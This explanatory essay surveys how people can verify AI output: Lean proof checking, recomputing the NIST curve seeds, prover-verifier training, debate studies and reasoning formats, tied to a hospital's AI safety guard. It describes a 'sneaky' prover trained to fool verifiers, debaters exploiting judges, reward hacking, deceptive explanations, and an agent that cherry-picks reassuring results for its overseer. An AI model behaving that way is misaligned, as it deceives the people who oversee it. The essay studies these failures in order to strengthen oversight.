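Mathematics comes closest to having a perfect check. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes Lean as a programming language and proof assistant in which people can write definitions, statements and proofs with complete precision. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step of a proof follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. Subramanian's notes on an MIT lecture, *Lean* (2026), describe this design as a trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The kernel checks a proof in the same way whether a professor or a neural network wrote it. De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, points out in *Lean* that people can also export a proof and check it independently, so they don't have to rely on a single checking program.

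Mathematicians wanted such a tool long before AI systems wrote proofs. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) says mathematics has a "trust bottleneck" because no researcher can personally verify every result.

The bottleneck got much tighter on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two used a construction that depended on that argument.

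About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, and the three withdrawn ones did not. That alone is weak evidence for Lean, because all three failed from the same error, and with 55% of the manuscripts lacking code, a random error would probably have occurred in one of those anyway. A better reason to trust Lean is that its kernel rejects any proof with a step that doesn't follow from the previous ones, and a wrong sign produces such a step. The kernel would also have rejected Claude 3.7 Sonnet's solution to the Putnam problem, in which the model reached a correct answer without proving it.

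People still have to make sure that Lean has checked the right statement. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, stating that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b and c and every n ≥ 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed, although it would never accept a proof of it. A misstatement that was true and easy to prove could do more harm, because Lean would accept the proof and readers might mistake it for a proof of something much harder.

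Of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the main theorem. One manuscript is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, and its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more.

Just reading the statement can take a lot of work. An AI system from the company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the definitions behind the statement take up about 5,600 lines. Buzzard has yet to meet anyone who claims to have carefully checked the hardest of them. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that the system proved it, presumably because a mistake in the definitions would probably have made the theorem false.

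Somebody also has to run the check. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He refused to make any claims about the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had also isolated the code from the rest of his computer, since code from an AI system could in theory delete all his files. Lean's kernel, the program that checks the proof, was also written by people and has had at least one bug that affected its soundness.

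None of these tasks requires any knowledge of how the model found its proofs.

### An answer that anyone can recompute

Some questions have no proof of this kind, but once someone has found the answer, other people can easily test it. One example involves ECDSA, a widely used method for signing digital messages so that others can verify who sent them. It relies on mathematical objects called elliptic curves. The American standards agency NIST published a set of these curves in 2000, each derived from a starting number called a seed. The National Security Agency had supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from, and some people feared that it had tried huge numbers of them until it found one that gave a curve with a secret weakness.

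According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best story anyone had was that Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, had made the seeds by scrambling a joke like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Nobody could remember the exact words, and people who tried to find them failed.

Claude proposed a more mundane explanation, that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock time. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, checked this by writing a separate version of the program. It feeds a date and time into the generator, takes 20 bytes at a time as a possible seed, and rejects any seed that doesn't give a valid curve. With the time set to 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd seed it tries is the published seed for P-256, one of the standard curves.

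This could hardly be a coincidence. A program that tried 10,000 seeds for every second of 1997 and 1998 would try about 6 × 10¹¹ in total. There are 2¹⁶⁰ (about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸) possible 20-byte seeds, so the chance that an unrelated seed would appear among those candidates is about 4 in 10³⁷. Valsorda also got matches for the other curves.

Valsorda didn't need to know anything about Claude's reasoning to confirm the result. The seeds still contained the evidence, even though people's recollections of how the seeds originated had turned out to be false.

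The explanation has a gap, because the program also produces about as many valid seeds that NIST never published, and nobody has found the rule that decided between them. Someone could suspect that the NSA used this freedom to pick a weak curve, so Valsorda calculated how many options the agency could have had. Even if it could choose any second in those two years and any of the first 16 suitable seeds, it had only 63 million × 16, or about a billion (2³⁰), options. A technique that two cryptographers had described for planting a weakness would have exploited a choice among about 2⁷⁰. An incomplete explanation can therefore still justify a conclusion if someone can show that the missing part is too small to matter.

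The hospital can also test parts of the guard's argument this way, for example by restoring the backup. But the database changes every day, while the seeds have stayed the same since 1997, so a successful test of the backup becomes weaker evidence within days.

### Training a model to write checkable solutions

Running a program won't settle every step of an argument, and people have limited time to read. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained a large model to write solutions that a much smaller model could check. They used GPT-4 models and school mathematics problems with known answers. Each round had two stages:

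1. They trained the small model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions from earlier rounds.
2. They trained the large model, the prover, in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earned rewards for incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier.

The next verifier then learned from the sneaky solutions that had fooled the previous one.

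The researchers wanted the prover and verifier to have two properties, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution from any similar prover, including one that is trying to fool it. The administrator lacked soundness, since she accepted 60% of the unsound arguments. A verifier trained only on honest mistakes might lack it too.

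For comparison, the researchers trained a prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct, and they became slower and less accurate as the prover's training went on.

Over successive rounds of prover-verifier training, the contractors got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they found these solutions as easy to judge as those from before the training, although the prover solved many more problems. It still solved fewer than the prover trained only for correct answers, a shortfall the researchers call a legibility tax.

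The sneaky prover also improved. Its early solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones might have a single mistake, such as an equation that misrepresented one sentence of the problem. The contractors got worse at judging these solutions, though this result comes from a pilot study with some design flaws.

How robust the verifiers became depended heavily on their size. The researchers attacked them with new provers trained only to deceive them or only to convince them. Against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power, no attack succeeded after the first round. Verifiers with a thousandth remained vulnerable until four rounds later. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, perhaps because the sneaky prover could easily predict its mistakes.

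*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) separates the answer from its justification further by using two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, learns to rewrite the solution so that a verifier can check it. The first model doesn't change, so it loses no accuracy. The translated solutions looked easier to check, but nobody had tested this on human readers. The translator writes its text after the first model has finished, so the text can't be how that model reached its answer. That doesn't count against the translated solution if it passes the check.

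All this training needs problems with known answers. A company could create some for its guard by running thousands of scripts on copies of databases and recording which ones destroyed data. It would have far fewer examples of rare disasters, or of harms that don't show up in a copy.

### Letting a second model object

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people are in a consultancy whenever they decide whether to accept one model's answer. The administrator is in this position when she questions the guard.

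In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods using little-known scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who each had three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose between two statements before the exchange and again after it. The experiments with people had 507 participants in total.

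| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate followed by a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate clearly helped people, but 57.6% isn't much better than the 50% expected from guessing. They started below 50% partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. When the second question was about a related point that the debate hadn't covered, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. The decline for Claude Sonnet 4 could also be due to chance (p = 0.068), but most of the model judges showed no gain comparable to people's.

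When similar judges discussed their answers, a minority with the right answer abandoned it more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. The pattern reversed in more diverse groups.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found a more specific condition for success. They used programming tasks and visual logic puzzles, for which a computer can determine the right answer. One model proposed a solution and argued for it, and a second model, the critic, agreed or disagreed. Unlike Carro's debaters, neither model had to defend a position the researchers chose.

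Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five combinations of models, by 7 to 16 points on a version of the F1 score. Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting incorrect solutions it would otherwise have accepted. In these three combinations, the critic was better than the judge at recognising mistakes, and the judge tested the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own after seeing the critic's objection, which it weighed as testimony instead of testing.

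Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so one independent critique provided most of the benefit. If this holds for safety verdicts, the hospital could have a second model identify the most serious flaw in the guard's argument and then check that flaw. But five combinations are too few to establish a general rule, and Elasky and colleagues don't know whether the result extends to questions that a computer can't settle.

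Developers can also reward models for winning debates. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which this training reduced reward hacking compared with a standard method. In another study, it improved mathematical accuracy, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

### Do reasons help people catch mistakes?

If the administrator does the checking herself, the guard's reasons could help her find its mistakes or make her less inclined to look for them. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation, whether or not it was correct. Valdemar Danry and colleagues later tested deliberately deceptive explanations on about 1,200 people, who judged whether news headlines were true. The deceptive explanations persuaded people more than honest ones did, and misled them more than false labels without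 explanations did. People found the deceptive explanations less credible when the reasons didn't logically support the label, so readers can catch some bad arguments even without checking the facts.

Earlier work by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld suggests that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) cite this work in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* and test how the layout of the reasoning affects people's ability to verify answers. GPT-5 wrote solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats, and the researchers planted one error in some of the solutions. Fifty participants then had to identify the faulty step or report that there was no error.

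| How the reasoning was set out | Preferred this format | Found the planted error | Reported an error in correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |
| The most common answer from several attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
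| A direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |

The most popular format, a plan followed by its execution, was one of the worst for finding errors, and simple step-by-step reasoning was the best. Participants most often said that errors were easiest to locate in the series of smaller problems. They located most of the errors in it, but they also raised the most false alarms there.

These percentages come from small samples. Each participant checked only one problem in each format, so the difference between false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% is at most six or seven people. The difference between 95.5% and 57.1% is harder to attribute to chance. The solutions were also only about four steps long, and the participants knew they were looking for errors, whereas an administrator who has to approve 50 scripts in a morning may not check for them.

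A company that asks customers which explanations they prefer could therefore choose a format that makes mistakes harder to find. It would learn more by planting errors in its guard's explanations and counting how many the customers catch.

### Where checking runs out

A safety verdict is a forecast, so it can't be proved the way a theorem can. Someone could use Lean to prove, for instance, that the clean-up script never deletes the only entry with a particular name and date of birth, since it always keeps the newer of two matching entries. But two patients can share a name and a date of birth, so one of them could still lose their record. As with the false version of Fermat's theorem, the problem is in the statement being proved. A useful theorem would have to be about patients, and the database doesn't reliably show which entries belong to the same patient. A theorem about the script also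 can't establish whether the backup's disk will fail.

Running the script wouldn't settle whether 66% was the right estimate. If the records survived, that would be an outcome the guard had given a 34% chance. The hospital could compare hundreds of the guard's verdicts with what happened, but that wouldn't confirm this particular estimate.

Someone can argue for a false conclusion using only true statements, by selecting which ones to include. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports that when people made mistakes in consultancies, it was often because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

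Suppose there are ten independent checks the hospital could run on a script, each of which gives the right indication 70% of the time. Before seeing any results, the administrator thinks there is a 50% chance that the script is dangerous. She then sees three reassuring results. If someone picked those three checks at random, the chance that the script is dangerous falls to:

0.3³ / (0.3³ + 0.7³) = 0.027 / 0.370 ≈ 7%

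But suppose the AI agent that would run the script has all ten results and shows her three reassuring ones whenever it can. A dangerous script will produce at least three reassuring results about 62% of the time, and a safe one nearly always will. The chance that the script is dangerous is then 0.62 / (0.62 + 1.00), or about 38%. She has seen the same three true results in both cases, so checking them again wouldn't help. She has to know how they were chosen. It would be safer to decide on the checks in advance, or to have a second model look for the most worrying result.

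A sound argument about one script also doesn't show how the guard will judge the next one. Suppose the guard gives a sound argument against the clean-up script, but the word "purge" in the comment caused its verdict. Someone later submits a script with the same fault but no such comment. The guard rates the risk at 0.5%, below the hospital's limit of 1%, and the script runs. It takes a separate test to find out whether a guard's stated reasons predict its other verdicts.

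The administrator probably wouldn't see an argument for that second verdict, because people rarely ask why a guard has allowed something. If she checks only the arguments for blocked scripts, she can find false alarms but not missed dangers. To find those, she would also have to check the safety of a random sample of the allowed scripts.

### What the administrator can check

The parts of the case against the clean-up script differ widely in how well she can check them:

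| Part of the case | How to check it | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The script compares only names and dates of birth | Read the code | Almost nothing |
| Some different patients share both | Compare addresses in the matching entries | Patients who have moved, or entries with no address |
| The script would delete some patients' only entry | Run it on a copy of the database | Entries added since the copy was made |
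| No working backup exists | Restore the backup on a spare machine | Whether it will work next time |
| Without a backup, the chance of losing records is 90% | Look at similar accidents | Whether they are similar enough |
| Nothing else could go wrong | There is no complete check | Any danger that nobody has thought of |
| The overall risk is 66% | Compare many such verdicts with the outcomes | Whether this script is typical |

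The first four checks may be enough. If the copy loses patient records and the backup won't restore, the script is too dangerous to run, regardless of how the guard reached its verdict. The administrator now has her own evidence, so she no longer has to rely on the guard.

If the copy leaves nobody out and the backup restores perfectly, most of the 66% risk disappears. The rest is the risk of something that neither the guard nor the engineer has mentioned, and at a hospital with a limit of 1%, even a small remaining risk can decide whether the script runs. Nobody can check the estimate of that remaining risk piece by piece. It might reflect what the guard has learned from thousands of similar accidents, or it might come from a word in a comment, so for this part of the verdict the administrator still needs to know how the guard reached it.
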